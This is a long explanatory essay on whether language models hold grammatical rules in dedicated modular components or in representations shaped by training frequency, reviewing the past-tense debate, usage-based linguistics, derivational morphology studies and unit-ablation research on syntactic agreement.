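# Are grammatical rules in language models stored as fixed modules or shaped by the training data?

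## Two accounts of grammatical knowledge and what they mean for a language model

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict words from large amounts of text. Its makers write no grammar into it, yet it learns to follow grammatical patterns. *Construction Grammar and Language Models* (Tayyar Madabushi, Romain and colleagues, 2024) describes how networks trained only on word prediction pick up long-distance agreement, as in "the keys to the cabinet are", where the verb agrees with "keys" and not "cabinet". The networks learn agreement incidentally, because it helps them predict the next word.

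Researchers disagree about what the network acquires. On the modular account, a separable component carries each grammatical rule and works the same way whatever words or constructions are involved. ("Component" here means any internal part that a study singles out.) On the usage-based account, grammatical knowledge builds up from stored experience, so it keeps traces of particular words and constructions and how often they occur. Both accounts began as theories of the human mind, and their history explains much of what people now look for inside language models.

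### The modular account

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave "module" its technical sense in his 1983 book *The Modularity of Mind*. His summary of the book, *Precis of The Modularity of Mind* (Fodor, 1985), compares a module to a special-purpose computer with a private database. The module can use its current input and its database, but it cannot access at least some of what the rest of the mind knows. Fodor called this restriction informational encapsulation. His standard illustration is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines still look unequal to someone who has just measured them. A module for parsing sentences would likewise use only the sounds and a stored grammar, not the listener's other beliefs.

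The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) lists Fodor's nine marks of a module: domain specificity, mandatory operation, limited access for the rest of the mind, speed, encapsulation, shallow outputs, a fixed neural architecture, characteristic patterns of breakdown, and a characteristic course of development. Encapsulation is the most important. To count as a module, a system needs most of these marks to an appreciable degree, but not all of them.

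Some of the nine marks are of little use for a language model. The standard design runs every layer on every piece of text, so everything in it counts as "mandatory" and "fast". Other marks, such as dissociability and localisation, apply well. A system is dissociable if damage to it leaves other systems more or less intact. It is localised, in the encyclopedia's strong sense, if it occupies a bounded part of the machinery and that part does nothing else. A component that handles agreement but also does unrelated jobs is therefore not localised in this sense.

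Generative grammar, the tradition that Noam Chomsky founded in the 1950s, supplied the idea of what such a system would contain. *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg, 2025), which rejects this account, describes it as a set of rules that operate on broad categories such as noun and verb, plus a separate lexicon of words. Frequency, similarity and meaning may affect the words but not the rules. Marcus (2003) calls such rules algebraic because they state relations between variables. For example, the progressive form of an English verb is its stem plus "-ing", for any stem at all. Rules are attractive because they explain how people can use new words in new combinations. Someone who learns a new colour word, "simony", and a new noun, "blurk", can talk about "a simony blurk" at once.

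A rule and a module are nonetheless different. A network could treat all nouns alike without confining that ability to one part, and a separable part could hold only memorised phrases. The modular account as defined above therefore needs separate evidence that grammatical knowledge is held in a separable part and that it does not depend on the particular words.

### The past-tense debate

The English past tense became the test case for rules because it has both a productive pattern and a list of exceptions. Thousands of verbs take "-ed", and speakers readily extend it to new ones, but about 180 verbs have irregular past forms, such as "came" and "felt". Young children first use a few past forms, mostly irregular and mostly correct. Later they say "goed". When they are shown a man who is "ricking" and asked what he did yesterday, they answer "ricked". They could not have heard either form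 from adults, so many psychologists concluded that the child had acquired a rule.

In 1986 Rumelhart and McClelland, in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, offered a network that had no rule in it. One set of units encodes the sound of the verb stem, another the sound of its past form, and a weighted connection runs from every input unit to every output unit. All the weights start at zero. Each output unit *i* adds up what reaches it,

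net*ᵢ* = Σ*ⱼ* *wᵢⱼ aⱼ*,

where *aⱼ* is 1 if input unit *j* is on and 0 if it is off, and *wᵢⱼ* is the weight of the connection. The unit then switches on with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−(net*ᵢ* − θ*ᵢ*)/*T*)), where θ*ᵢ* is its threshold and *T* controls how random the response is. If a unit stays off when the correct past form needs it on, the weights from all active inputs rise by a small fixed amount and the threshold falls by the same amount. If it comes on wrongly, the changes go the other way.

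In Rumelhart and McClelland's model, the same weights handle regular and irregular verbs, and no unit represents a verb, "-ed" or a rule. They compared the result to a honeycomb. A rule can describe the honeycomb's regular shape, but the shape comes from balls of wax pressing on one another, and the rule isn't stored in the wax.

Pinker and Prince replied two years later in *On Language and Connectionism*. They granted that the network reproduced several stages and errors of child speech, but listed eight faults, including that it could not represent certain words, that it could learn rules found in no human language, and that it failed to master the past tense. The distinctions they drew between kinds of connectionism have held up better than these criticisms, which concerned one small network. In implementational connectionism, a network carries out the steps of a symbolic system, and an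 investigator could match its parts to those steps. In eliminative connectionism, no such match exists, so no stage of the network's development corresponds to the arrival of a rule, and no damage removes exactly one rule. Pinker and Prince also allowed for an intermediate case, in which a network contains symbol-like parts that can be isolated, but not the ones a linguist would have specified in advance. This case deserves more attention than it usually gets, since a search for textbook rules could miss it completely.

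Pinker and his colleagues went on to develop the "words and rules" theory. McClelland and Patterson oppose the theory but summarise it fairly in *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections* (2002). On this theory, a speaker looks in memory for a stored exception such as "went". If there is none, a rule attaches "-ed" to any verb stem, regardless of its sound, meaning or frequency. McClelland and Patterson dispute that the rule is this uniform. They cite a study by Albright and Hayes in which people gave higher ratings to the regular past tense of an invented verb when it sounded like verbs that are reliably regular. One such group is the more than 300 English verbs that end like "rush" or "laugh", all of which are regular. A rule that ignores sound should produce no such preference.

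McClelland and Patterson also dispute that the rule is separable from memory. Ullman and colleagues had reported a patient with damage to the front of the left hemisphere who produced the correct past tense for 69% of irregular verbs, 20% of regular ones and 5% of invented ones, as though the injury had removed the rule and spared the memory. McClelland and Patterson suggest that trouble with speech sounds might explain the gap, because the regular forms in that test ended in longer consonant clusters (2.0 consonants on average, against 1.2 for the irregular forms). A selective loss points to a separate rule only when the two sets of items are equally hard in other respects.

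Looking back on the debate after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) found it unclear which side had won. They thought its lasting effect was to shift attention from abstract descriptions of linguistic competence to the statistics of the language that learners encounter.

### The usage-based account

Usage-based accounts of grammar start from individual utterances. In *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models*, Bonial, Post and colleagues (2026) summarise the view of Joan Bybee, one of the main proponents of this approach, that speakers retain rich information with each piece of language they encounter, then classify and organise it. Repetition entrenches a pattern, making it more routine and increasing its influence on later use.

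If that is right, "walked" leaves a trace in memory just as "went" does, even though a rule could have produced it. Stored regular forms do not refute the words-and-rules theory, which allows speakers to store them and claims only that they don't have to. The two accounts disagree about new forms. On the modular account, a speaker with no stored form uses a process that ignores how common the word is or how familiar it sounds. Usage-based linguists hold that this process also draws on stored examples.

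Michael Tomasello and others have described how abstraction could develop from such memories. In the sequence Bonial and colleagues give, a child begins with phrases tied to particular words, such as "want" plus a food or drink, and later "want" plus a toy. The child generalises over what follows "want", then notices what the words before it have in common, and then what "want" shares with other verbs. Something like the category "verb" develops late, as a result of this process.

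Adele Goldberg contributed the idea of the construction, a recurring pattern of form and meaning that speakers learn as a unit. Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg apply the term to single words, idioms, partly filled frames such as "X is the new Y", and abstract patterns such as questions and relative clauses. The open slots in a construction differ from the variables in a rule because meaning, sound and convention restrict what can fill them. "Semiconductor chips are the new oil" makes sense, but "orange is the new oil" hardly does. English speakers accept "she told them something" but balk at "she proclaimed them something", though both verbs concern speech. Such knowledge is item-specific, meaning that it attaches to a particular word, or to a word combined with a category, and the general pattern does not predict it.

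Learners also need some way to avoid overgeneralizing. Usage-based linguists explain this by statistical preemption, in which a child who keeps hearing "went" where "goed" would fit concludes that "goed" is not available. Bonial and colleagues also cite a study by Theakston in which children and adults judged verbs used in the wrong sentence frame. Both groups found the errors more acceptable with rare verbs than with common ones, which is hard to explain if grammaticality depends on categories alone.

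The usage-based account still allows that people generalise. Weissweiler and colleagues explicitly include rule-like constructions as a limiting case, at the abstract end of a network that also contains idioms and single words. This makes the account more plausible but also harder to test, because a pattern that a speaker has met with thousands of different words may look exactly like a rule from the outside.

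### What "fixed" can mean when training sets every weight

Fodor expected modules to be largely innate, developing according to an internal programme that experience triggers but does not shape. No grammatical component of an ordinary language model could be innate in this sense. Engineers choose the architecture, but the numbers inside it, called weights, typically start out random, and training adjusts all of them. If "fixed" meant innate, it would follow immediately that these models do not store grammar in fixed modules.

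"Fixed" is most useful here if it means "unchanged" and we specify across what. A component for agreement may work the same way for "key" as for a noun that occurred ten times in the training text. It may also work the same way in a plain statement, a question and a cleft ("it was the keys that were missing"), and it may reappear in much the same form in another model trained on a different mixture of text. A component can have some of these properties without the others. One model might have a component that handles all nouns equally well, while a second model, trained on fewer questions, has no such component for questions. The rule would then be general within the first model but still depend on the training data.

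Learning is therefore compatible with modularity. Philosophers describe a related kind of module in people, the diachronic module, whose settings vary with the environment in which it develops. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses language as its example. Children in different places learn different languages but, on the generative view, share one underlying competence.

Experiments on networks also separate the origin of a structure from its form. In *Not-So-Strange Love*, McCoy (2026) describes how he and colleagues trained a network on many artificial languages that all obeyed a generative theory of syllable structure. The network learned what those languages had in common. It could then learn a new syllable pattern from 100 examples, where a standard network needed 20,000, and it extended the pattern to words longer than any it had seen. Its bias toward formal structure came from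 training data that the researchers had designed to instill it.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. After the final layer, it converts the last token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

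Each layer adds to the vectors it receives and passes them on. The running vector at a token position, to which every layer adds its output, has the name residual stream. One layer changes it roughly as follows:

new stream = old stream + outputs of the attention heads + output of the MLP block.

Attention heads move information between positions. For example, after "The keys to the cabinet", the model has to predict a verb. At "cabinet", a head computes a weight for each token so far, mixes information from those tokens in proportion to the weights, and adds the result to the stream at "cabinet". A head that gave most of its weight to "keys" could bring the information that the subject is plural to the position where the model predicts the verb. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) block works on one position at a time. It contains many units, sometimes called neurons, each of which responds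 to some pattern in the stream by adding something back to it.

A transformer's activations are the numbers it computes on a given sentence. They change with every sentence, whereas the weights stay fixed after training. Every sentence passes through the same attention heads and MLP blocks, so a component counts as shared between two constructions only if it makes the same contribution to both. Because these contributions add up in the residual stream, researchers can remove or replace one and see how the prediction changes.

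### Minimal pairs

Researchers usually test whether a model follows a grammatical pattern by giving it minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ only in the property being tested. The model succeeds on a pair if it assigns a higher probability to the acceptable sentence.

| Pattern | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | The keys to the cabinet are on the table. | The keys to the cabinet is on the table. |
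| Filler-gap dependency | Brett knew what many waiters find. | Brett knew that many waiters find. |
| Negative polarity item | No student has ever complained. | Some student has ever complained. |

In the agreement pair, the verb has to match "keys" even though "cabinet" is closer. A filler-gap dependency links a fronted phrase to the empty position where the reader interprets it. In the example, "what" is the object of "find", and replacing "what" with "that" leaves the verb without an object. *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language* (Boleda, 2026) includes this pair, which comes from BLiMP, a widely used benchmark. Negative polarity items are words such as "ever" that need a suitable environment, usually a negative one. "No student" provides such an environment, but "some student" does not.

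Weissweiler and colleagues criticize the simple division into acceptable and unacceptable, pointing out that human judgments come in degrees. They give a case where this changed the result. Dentella and colleagues compared language models with yes-or-no labels and found poor agreement, but Hu and colleagues found a strong positive correlation when they compared graded scores from models with the human judgments from that study.

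### Current positions on language models

Weissweiler and colleagues argue that testing models against strict rules is a mistake. In one well-known test, a model that has seen "Jane gave the cake to John" is supposed to generalise to "Jane gave John the cake". But speakers choose between those two patterns according to the verb, the dialect and what the conversation has already established, so a model that does not treat them as interchangeable may be closer to human usage than its test result suggests. But they also report that models have failed to distinguish "so heavy that it fell", where the weight causes the fall, from "so happy that she won", where the happiness does not cause the win. Their argument is mostly about what models should be able to do, and it leaves open which internal parts do it. Because they allow for rule-like constructions, finding one very general component would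 not refute them.

Learning from usage also doesn't guarantee that a model learns as people do. Bonial and colleagues tested models with mismatched phrases such as "I drank the bottle", and the larger ones reinterpreted the odd word correctly, even when it was invented. The study also tested statistical preemption. English speakers avoid "the asleep cat" and extend the restriction to made-up adjectives of the same shape, but even the largest models did not. Bonial and colleagues suggest this difference arises because a model can detect a strange combination that appears in the text, but has no record of one that speakers avoid.

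McCoy wrote in response to Futrell and Mahowald, who had called language models "a proof of concept for gradient, usage-based theories of language". He agrees that standard models are statistical and start without grammatical constraints, but points out that they need far more text than a child hears and that their grammar is less impressive when they are trained on realistic amounts. Since his syllable network shows that a neural network can embody a generative theory, he concludes that the success of language models vindicates neither tradition. He leaves open whether ordinary models have already picked up formal structure, perhaps from the computer code in their training data. He adds that one system can be discrete in an idealised description and graded in its actual workings. His own network is an example, since it could learn languages that the theory ruled out as impossible, only very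 slowly. This may reconcile linguists, but a question about a network's components is about its actual workings.

Gemma Boleda proposes that language models combine the two. Language is partly regular and partly messy, and networks can develop both near-symbolic encoding, where one identifiable part does one job, and distributed encoding, which spreads information over many parts. She expected grammar to tend towards near-symbolic encoding and word meaning towards distributed encoding. For example, Bau and colleagues changed the value of a single neuron in a translation model, which turned the French past "a appuyé" ("supported") into the present "appuie".

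In a January 2026 talk, Boleda raised doubts about this view herself. She, Macocco and others had found that in many models a few dimensions of the last layer take extreme values on most inputs. In several of these models, the dimensions push predictions towards frequent words such as "the" by default. The mechanism is nearly discrete, as one would expect from her proposal, but it handles word frequency rather than grammar. Unfinished work on how much of a network each prediction uses has so far found little sign that near-symbolic processing is widespread. Her survey with Graichen and De-Dios-Flores, still under review at the time, covers 337 articles on syntax in transformers. Of these, 69% deal with English alone, and 30% of the results concern BERT, a model from 2018. She also worries that researchers usually take a classical notion such as agreement and check whether a model encodes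 it, which can produce tidy examples without showing how common they are.

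## What each account predicts, and why outputs alone do not decide

Both accounts predict that a trained model contains parts that affect grammar, so finding a component that influences verb agreement does not favour either one. They differ on five questions about what that component is like.

| Question | Modular account | Usage-based account |
|---|---|---|
| Do a few parts of the network do the work? | Yes | No firm prediction |
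| Do different constructions use the same component? | Yes | To the extent that the constructions resemble one another |
| Does it work equally well for all words? | Yes | Better for words that resemble familiar examples |
| Is its strength independent of frequency? | Yes | No, repetition strengthens it |
| Can researchers remove it without harming other abilities? | Yes | Usually not, because the same stored experience supports many abilities |

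How many parts count as "a few" depends on the size of the network. GPT-2 small, which is often used in this research, has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Ten heads would be a small part of it, but a hundred would not. A stricter test is ablation, in which researchers switch a component off and measure what the model can no longer do. If switching off ten heads ruins both agreement and the model's ability to continue a list, the heads are few but not dedicated to grammar.

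Item-specific behaviour need not come from frequency. English speakers avoid "explain him the problem", an example from Weissweiler and colleagues, even though "explain" is a common verb.

A model can therefore be modular in one respect and shaped by usage in another. Suppose the same few heads copy the subject's number to the verb's position in statements, questions and clefts. If the subject is a rare noun, the earlier layers may not have established that it is plural, and the heads will then copy a weak signal. Agreement therefore gets worse as nouns get rarer, even though the three constructions share the same heads. *Everyone Was Right* (Houghton, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found a mixed result in six pretrained models, whose word representations combined general information about a word class with information specific to one word in that class.

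Tests on a model's outputs can show whether it does better on some words than on others and whether its errors follow frequency. They cannot show how many parts of the model are involved, whether two constructions use the same parts, or what else those parts do. Even where outputs are informative, they are uncertain evidence of what the model has stored.

### The choice between -ity and -ness

Agreement is so regular that a rule and an analogy with stored examples usually give the same answer. *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2024) therefore examines a less regular part of English, the choice between -ity and -ness when speakers turn adjectives into nouns. The end of the adjective often determines the choice. Adjectives in -able mostly take -ity ("availability") and those in -ish take -ness ("selfishness").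 Adjectives in -ive and -ous can take either, as in "sensitivity" and "manipulativeness".

They tested GPT-J, a 2021 model with about 6 billion parameters, because its training text, the Pile, is public. For each of these four endings, they generated 50 invented adjectives, such as "tegornable", "friquish", "cormasive" and "momogorous", and checked that neither the adjectives nor the nouns formed from them occurred in the Pile. They then put each adjective into 12 different prompts and took the noun with the higher probability as GPT-J's choice.

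For comparison, Hofmann and colleagues fitted two models from cognitive science to the real adjective-noun pairs in the Pile. The Minimal Generalization Learner starts from individual pairs, merges those with shared features into broader rules, and scores each rule by how reliably it holds. Given a new adjective, it applies the highest-scoring rule that fits. The Generalized Context Model stores the pairs without building rules. It adds up the new adjective's similarity to every stored adjective that takes -ity, does the same for -ness, and picks the ending with the larger total. They fitted one version of each model that counts each distinct word once (by type) and another that counts every occurrence (by token). The table gives the share of GPT-J's choices that each version matched.

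| Adjective ending | Rules, by type | Rules, by token | Analogy, by type | Analogy, by token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| -ish | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| -ive | 65.8% | 66.2% | 62.2% | 68.8% |
| -ous | 65.7% | 61.3% | 61.0% | 70.3% |

All four versions always predicted -ity after -able and -ness after -ish, so the regular endings cannot distinguish them. On the variable endings, token-based analogy came closest to GPT-J. For the invented adjective "pepulative", the rule learner predicts "pepulativity" because it applies a reliable rule that adjectives in -tive take -ity. The token-based analogical model gives great weight to similar words that are common, and "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the Pile against 26 for "manipulativity", so it predicts "pepulativeness", which is also GPT-J's choice.

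The advantage for analogy is modest. On -ive adjectives, the token-based rule learner was not significantly worse, and even the best model agreed with GPT-J on only about seven choices in ten, compared with five by chance. The comparison also includes only one way of learning rules, and another might do better.

### Word frequency in the regular classes

These results left room for a mixed explanation, in which GPT-J uses rules for regular endings and analogy for variable ones. To test it, Hofmann and colleagues turned to real adjectives for which only one of the two nouns appears in the Pile. They measured GPT-J's confidence in that noun as

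confidence = log P(attested noun) − log P(unattested noun),

for example "selfishness" against "selfishity". They compared nouns that occur up to 10 times in the Pile with nouns that occur more than 100 times. If a rule produces the noun afresh each time, they argued, its frequency should not matter. But GPT-J was more confident about the frequent nouns for all ten endings they examined and with every prompt. The percentage gain was smallest for the endings that almost always take -ness, and it rose with the amount of competition between -ity and -ness (*r*² = 0.75). They concluded that GPT-J handles none of these endings by rule, and that rule-like behaviour is one end of a continuum.

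Good evidence suggests that GPT-J stores individual nouns. Across 48,995 adjectives, its choice matched the more common noun in the Pile 89.5% of the time. The match was 84.2% even for adjectives ending in -ive, where the ending alone is a poor predictor of the noun. But a model could store nouns and also have a rule, as in the words-and-rules theory. Training a model to predict text will also raise the probability of any frequent word, however the model forms new ones.

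A rule combined with memory could also explain the link with competition. Suppose a rule sets a base level of confidence for each ending, and memory adds a fixed bonus for frequent nouns. A bonus of 2 raises a confidence of 4 by 50%, but raises a confidence of 10 by only 20%. The percentage gain would then be smallest for the most regular endings, as Hofmann and colleagues found. Their frequency result does count against a model that forms every regular noun by rule and stores none, but it does not show how GPT-J forms a noun such as "friquishness", which has no frequency. GPT-J chose -ness in 598 of 600 trials with invented adjectives ending in -ish.

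Hofmann and colleagues also asked 22 English speakers to choose between the invented nouns. Analogy also best fitted their choices, but in its type-based form, which matched 76% of the majority choices for -ive and 64% for -ous. GPT-J matched 63% and 50%. GPT-4 matched 44% and 40%, though the researchers had to ask it for its preference because they could not obtain its probabilities. People seem to weigh how many different words follow a pattern, whereas GPT-J gives more weight to how often particular words occur. Usage-based linguists also give the number of different words a central role in extending a pattern, so GPT-J's behaviour does not fully match their account of people.

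GPT-J is now an old and small model, and later studies of generalization do not all support analogy. *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?* (2025) concerns inferences such as whether a counterfeit scarf is still a scarf. An analogical model, which reasons from known phrases such as "counterfeit purse", reproduced many of the inferences but not all. On new phrases it did worse than the best language model from an earlier study, and the two models' successes and failures were only weakly correlated. This is evidence against the idea that the language model used the same analogies.

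Other recent work finds that models generalise differently from people. *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) compares transformers that produce words character by character with 107 Spanish speakers who had completed the forms of invented verbs. The models learned the irregular pattern in real Spanish verbs but did not extend it as the speakers did. In *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026), people used the relation between active and passive sentences to generalise, while language models did consistently worse on passives than on actives. A fully general rule should work equally well for both forms, but the gap could also arise if a model had such a rule and another part of it had trouble with passives.

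### Memorisers that look abstract

The Generalized Context Model contains no rules, yet it assigned -ity to every new adjective ending in -able and -ness to every new one ending in -ish. Anyone who saw only those outputs might conclude that it used two rules. *Exemplars in Disguise* (Houghton and Kapatsinski, 2026) showed that evidence collected during training can lead to a similar mistake.

They were responding to *Humans and transformer LMs* (Jian and Manning, 2026), which tracked how GPT-2 small learned what follows different verbs. After "give … to the", the next word is usually a recipient, and after "go … to the" it is usually a place. At many points in training, Jian and Manning measured how much the model's next-word predictions differed between any two of 71 verbs, 35 like "give" and 36 like "go". The two classes separated about 50 training steps before verbs within a class began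 to differ. In two further verb classes, both kinds of difference appeared together. A simple learner that only counted words showed individual differences first. Jian and Manning concluded that GPT-2 has a bias towards abstraction.

Houghton and Kapatsinski applied the same tests to simulated learners that cannot form abstractions. They created two classes of 35 and 36 artificial verbs and a vocabulary of 1,000 words, and gave each verb 50 words that are especially likely to follow it. In one of their settings, all verbs share 10 of these words, verbs of the same class share another 25, and the remaining 15 are largely the verb's own. The learner receives words drawn at random from each verb's preferences, and estimates the probability of word *t* after verb *v* as

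P(*t* | *v*) = (*c* + *k*) / (*n* + *kV*),

where *c* is the number of times *t* has followed *v*, *n* is the total number of words observed after *v*, and *V* is the size of the vocabulary. The learner keeps a separate tally for every verb, so nothing it observes about one verb affects its predictions for another.

The learner starts as though it had already seen every word *k* times, so a larger *k* makes its probabilities change less with each observation. Every word starts with a probability of 0.001. After one observation, the observed word's probability rises to 0.092 if *k* is 0.01, but only to 0.002 if *k* is 1.

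To compare two verbs, Houghton and Kapatsinski used Jian and Manning's measure, the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

D(*P*, *Q*) = H((*P* + *Q*)/2) − ½[H(*P*) + H(*Q*)].

Here *P* and *Q* are the predictions for the two verbs, and H is entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. The result is 0 when the predictions are identical. Class-level learning begins when at least 10% of the verbs are significantly closer to their own class than to the other. Item-level learning begins when the average distance between verbs of the same class stays above 0.01 for three steps in a row.

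When *k* was 0.1 or less, item-level learning came first in 98% to 99% of runs. At 0.5, each order occurred in about 40% of runs, and most of the rest were ties. At 1, class-level learning came first in 70% of runs and item-level learning in 17%. The learners were memorisers at every value of *k*, which changed only how cautious they were. When Houghton and Kapatsinski made some verbs much more frequent than others, as in real text, the order still reversed, but at a higher *k*, about 3 to 5.

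The order reverses because the two tests treat distance differently. The class test compares distances with one another, so a learner can pass it while all the distances are tiny, whereas the item test requires them to reach a fixed size. A cautious learner's predictions stay close together for a long time, so it tends to pass the class test first. With a low *k*, the first few words push the verbs far apart, whether or not those words are typical of the class, and the learner passes the item test at once.

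Houghton and Kapatsinski confirmed the effect in an idealised learner without sampling noise, whose estimate moves smoothly from a uniform distribution to the verb's true one:

estimate = (1 − α) × uniform + α × true distribution.

The counting learner approaches this as *k* grows very large, with α = *n* / (*n* + *kV*). Class-level learning came first in 85% of these runs. The exceptions were mostly runs where little distinguished the classes and the verbs varied widely.

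The simulation does not show that GPT-2 is a memoriser, and Houghton and Kapatsinski do not claim that it does. Its verbs are artificial, and its values of *k* do not correspond directly to anything in a transformer. Houghton and Kapatsinski do suggest why a transformer might resemble a cautious learner. In *Transformers perform adaptive partial pooling*, Kapatsinski (2026) found that transformers combine evidence from related contexts to a degree that depends on frequency. The more distinct contexts a group contains, the more a prediction draws on the whole group. This pooling declines during training, so a single network's behaviour can be more general early on and more item-specific later.

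The memoriser cannot explain how a model handles new words, because it would give every word the same probability for a verb it had never seen. The Generalized Context Model can, because it also measures how similar a new word is to its stored examples. Together, the two learners show that neither the order in which abilities appear nor success on new regular words proves that a model has stored an abstraction.

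Outputs can still count against a specific proposal. If a rule would treat all regular nouns alike and a model does not, the model cannot be using that rule alone. Outputs are much weaker evidence of what a model stores, because learners that store quite different things can give the same answers to the same test.

Houghton and Kapatsinski go further and doubt that the distinction between abstract and item-specific knowledge is well defined for neural networks. A network that learns what usually follows "give" also learns much of what "give" shares with "sell", so it may have no separate knowledge of the verb class. This is a serious problem for any attempt to determine when a model acquires each kind of knowledge, but less of a problem for questions about components. Even if the same weights hold both kinds, researchers can test whether switching off part of the network affects every verb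 in a class or only some.

### Frequency effects alongside a general rule

The opposite mistake is to find that frequency affects a model's answers and conclude that the model has no general rule. *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers* (2021) examined this inference in BERT, a model that predicts hidden words in a sentence. Wei, Garrette and colleagues trained their own copies of BERT on Wikipedia so that they could count how often each word and combination occurred. They then hid the verb in a test sentence and checked whether BERT scored the singular or the plural form higher.

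BERT made errors on 3.3% of ordinary sentences when the subject and verb had occurred together in training, and on 8.8% when they had not. Ordinary sentences can contain other clues to the verb's number, so Wei and colleagues also built grammatical but meaningless ones, such as "The sheepdog of basic needs providers reviews a damaging effect". On these, the error rates were 15.6% and 17.6% respectively. A learner that had only memorised subject-verb pairs would be wrong half the time on unseen pairs. BERT had evidently learned something that extends beyond particular pairs, although it had seen each word separately.

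But BERT also made fewer errors on common verbs than on rare ones. Wei and colleagues considered a learner that applies the agreement rule correctly but sometimes misidentifies the words it applies to. Suppose it correctly identifies which of two verb forms is plural with probability 0.99 for a common verb and 0.80 for a rare one, and otherwise reverses them. Its error rate is then 1% for the common verb and 20% for the rare one, though it applies the same rule to both.

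To check this explanation, Wei and colleagues had to look inside the model. They used probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property from a model's activations, to test whether BERT had encoded each verb form as singular or plural. Failures to encode number accounted for the extra errors on rare verbs. On this evidence, the frequency effect came from how well BERT had learned the words, not from a weaker rule.

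The same explanation did not cover a second effect, which depends on how common a verb form is compared with the alternative. "Combat" is 102 times as common in the training text as "combats", partly because it is also a noun. In the meaningless sentences, BERT was wrong 2.2% of the time when the correct form was at least 16 times as common as the incorrect one, and 62.5% of the time when the incorrect form was at least 16 times as common. Wei and colleagues retrained BERT with altered word frequencies and confirmed that frequency causes such errors. They concluded that BERT generally follows the rule but cannot overcome a strong prior bias toward the common form.

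A model could show this effect and still have a general rule. Suppose the model adds a fixed amount of evidence from the rule to the logarithm of the ratio between the two forms' frequencies. For "combat" against "combats", the frequency term is ln 102, or about 4.6, in favour of "combat". A rule that added 4 units for the correct form of every verb would be too weak to produce "combats" here, but it would produce the correct form whenever the two forms were about equally common. The rule component would be as general as the modular account requires, and frequency would act through another part of the network. A model whose agreement component was weaker for "combats" could make exactly the same errors. Telling the two apart requires measuring the component's own contribution for each verb.

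## Locating the units and circuits that grammatical rules use

Researchers have to find a component before they can measure what it contributes to agreement. An early success came from LSTMs, networks that read a sentence one word at a time and carry a running summary from each word to the next. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) examined an LSTM unit by unit and found that it relied mainly on two units to remember whether a distant subject was singular or plural.

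In "The keys to the cabinet are", a number unit has to store "plural" at "keys", hold it past "cabinet" and release it at the verb. Other units, which track sentence structure, partly control when the number unit does each of these. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020), a follow-up by Lakretz and others, reports that the activity of one such syntax unit consistently tracked the link between the main subject and its verb across various constructions.

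A few units that do the same job in different constructions are close to what the modular account predicts. But an LSTM needs such units more than a transformer does, because it has to carry the subject's number through every word between the subject and the verb. A transformer's attention heads can retrieve the number from the subject when the model predicts the verb. Researchers therefore had to search transformers separately, with methods that could handle tens of thousands of units.

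### Functional localization

One such method, functional localization, comes from neuroscience. To find the brain areas that process language, researchers record activity while people read sentences and then lists of invented words, and look for areas that respond differently to the two. AlKhamissi and colleagues applied the same contrast to language models in 2025. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues narrowed the contrast to grammatical versus ungrammatical sentences in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2026).

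For English, they used the BLiMP benchmark, which has 1,000 minimal pairs for each of 67 grammatical phenomena, grouped into 12 categories. They tested seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. A "unit" in their study is one number in the residual stream after one layer. The version of Gemma 3 they used has 34 layers with 2,560 numbers each, or 87,040 units.

For each phenomenon, they ran all the sentences through the model, recorded every unit's activation at the last token, and ignored its sign, so that −3 and 3 both count as 3. They then compared the two sets of sentences with Welch's *t*-statistic:

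*t* = (mean of grammatical − mean of ungrammatical) / √(*s*₁²/*n*₁ + *s*₂²/*n*₂),

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard deviations of the unit's activation in the two sets, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of sentences. They kept the 1% of units with the highest *t*, about 870 in Gemma.

For a given difference in means, the *t*-statistic is larger when a unit's activations vary less within each set of sentences. Suppose a unit averages 2.0 on 1,000 grammatical sentences and 1.9 on 1,000 ungrammatical ones. Its *t* is about 22 if the standard deviation is 0.1, but only about 4.5 if it is 0.5. A high *t* means that the unit reliably distinguishes the two sets. The model may still not use that unit to choose between sentences, so the last step is to ablate the selected units and see whether performance drops.

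### How consistent the units are

Kryvosheieva and colleagues first checked whether the selection depended on the particular sentences. They split the pairs for each phenomenon in half and selected units from each half separately. The two selections shared between 63% and 95% of their units, compared with 1% expected by chance. When they used five sets of 200 pairs instead, between 21% and 84% of the units appeared in all five selections.

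As a control, they took only the grammatical sentences, labelled half of them "ungrammatical" at random, and repeated the procedure. The overlap fell to 1.03%, so the method evidently does not keep selecting the same units just because they are unusually active. The control is less useful for ruling out units that respond to something other than grammar. BLiMP's sentences come from templates, so the pairs for one phenomenon tend to change the same kind of word in the same kind of place. A unit that responded to that change would turn up in both halves, whether or not it had anything to do with grammar. Random labels do not create such a change, so the control does not test for these units.

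Results from other test sets are somewhat reassuring. For subject-verb agreement and filler-gap dependencies, Kryvosheieva and colleagues also selected units using sentences other researchers had written or collected. These units overlapped with the BLiMP units significantly more than expected by chance (*p* = 0.03).

### What happens when researchers switch them off

The ablation test used half of the pairs to select units and the other half to measure accuracy with those units set to zero. Accuracy fell by 7.61 percentage points on average, compared with 1.68 points when the same number of random units were set to zero.

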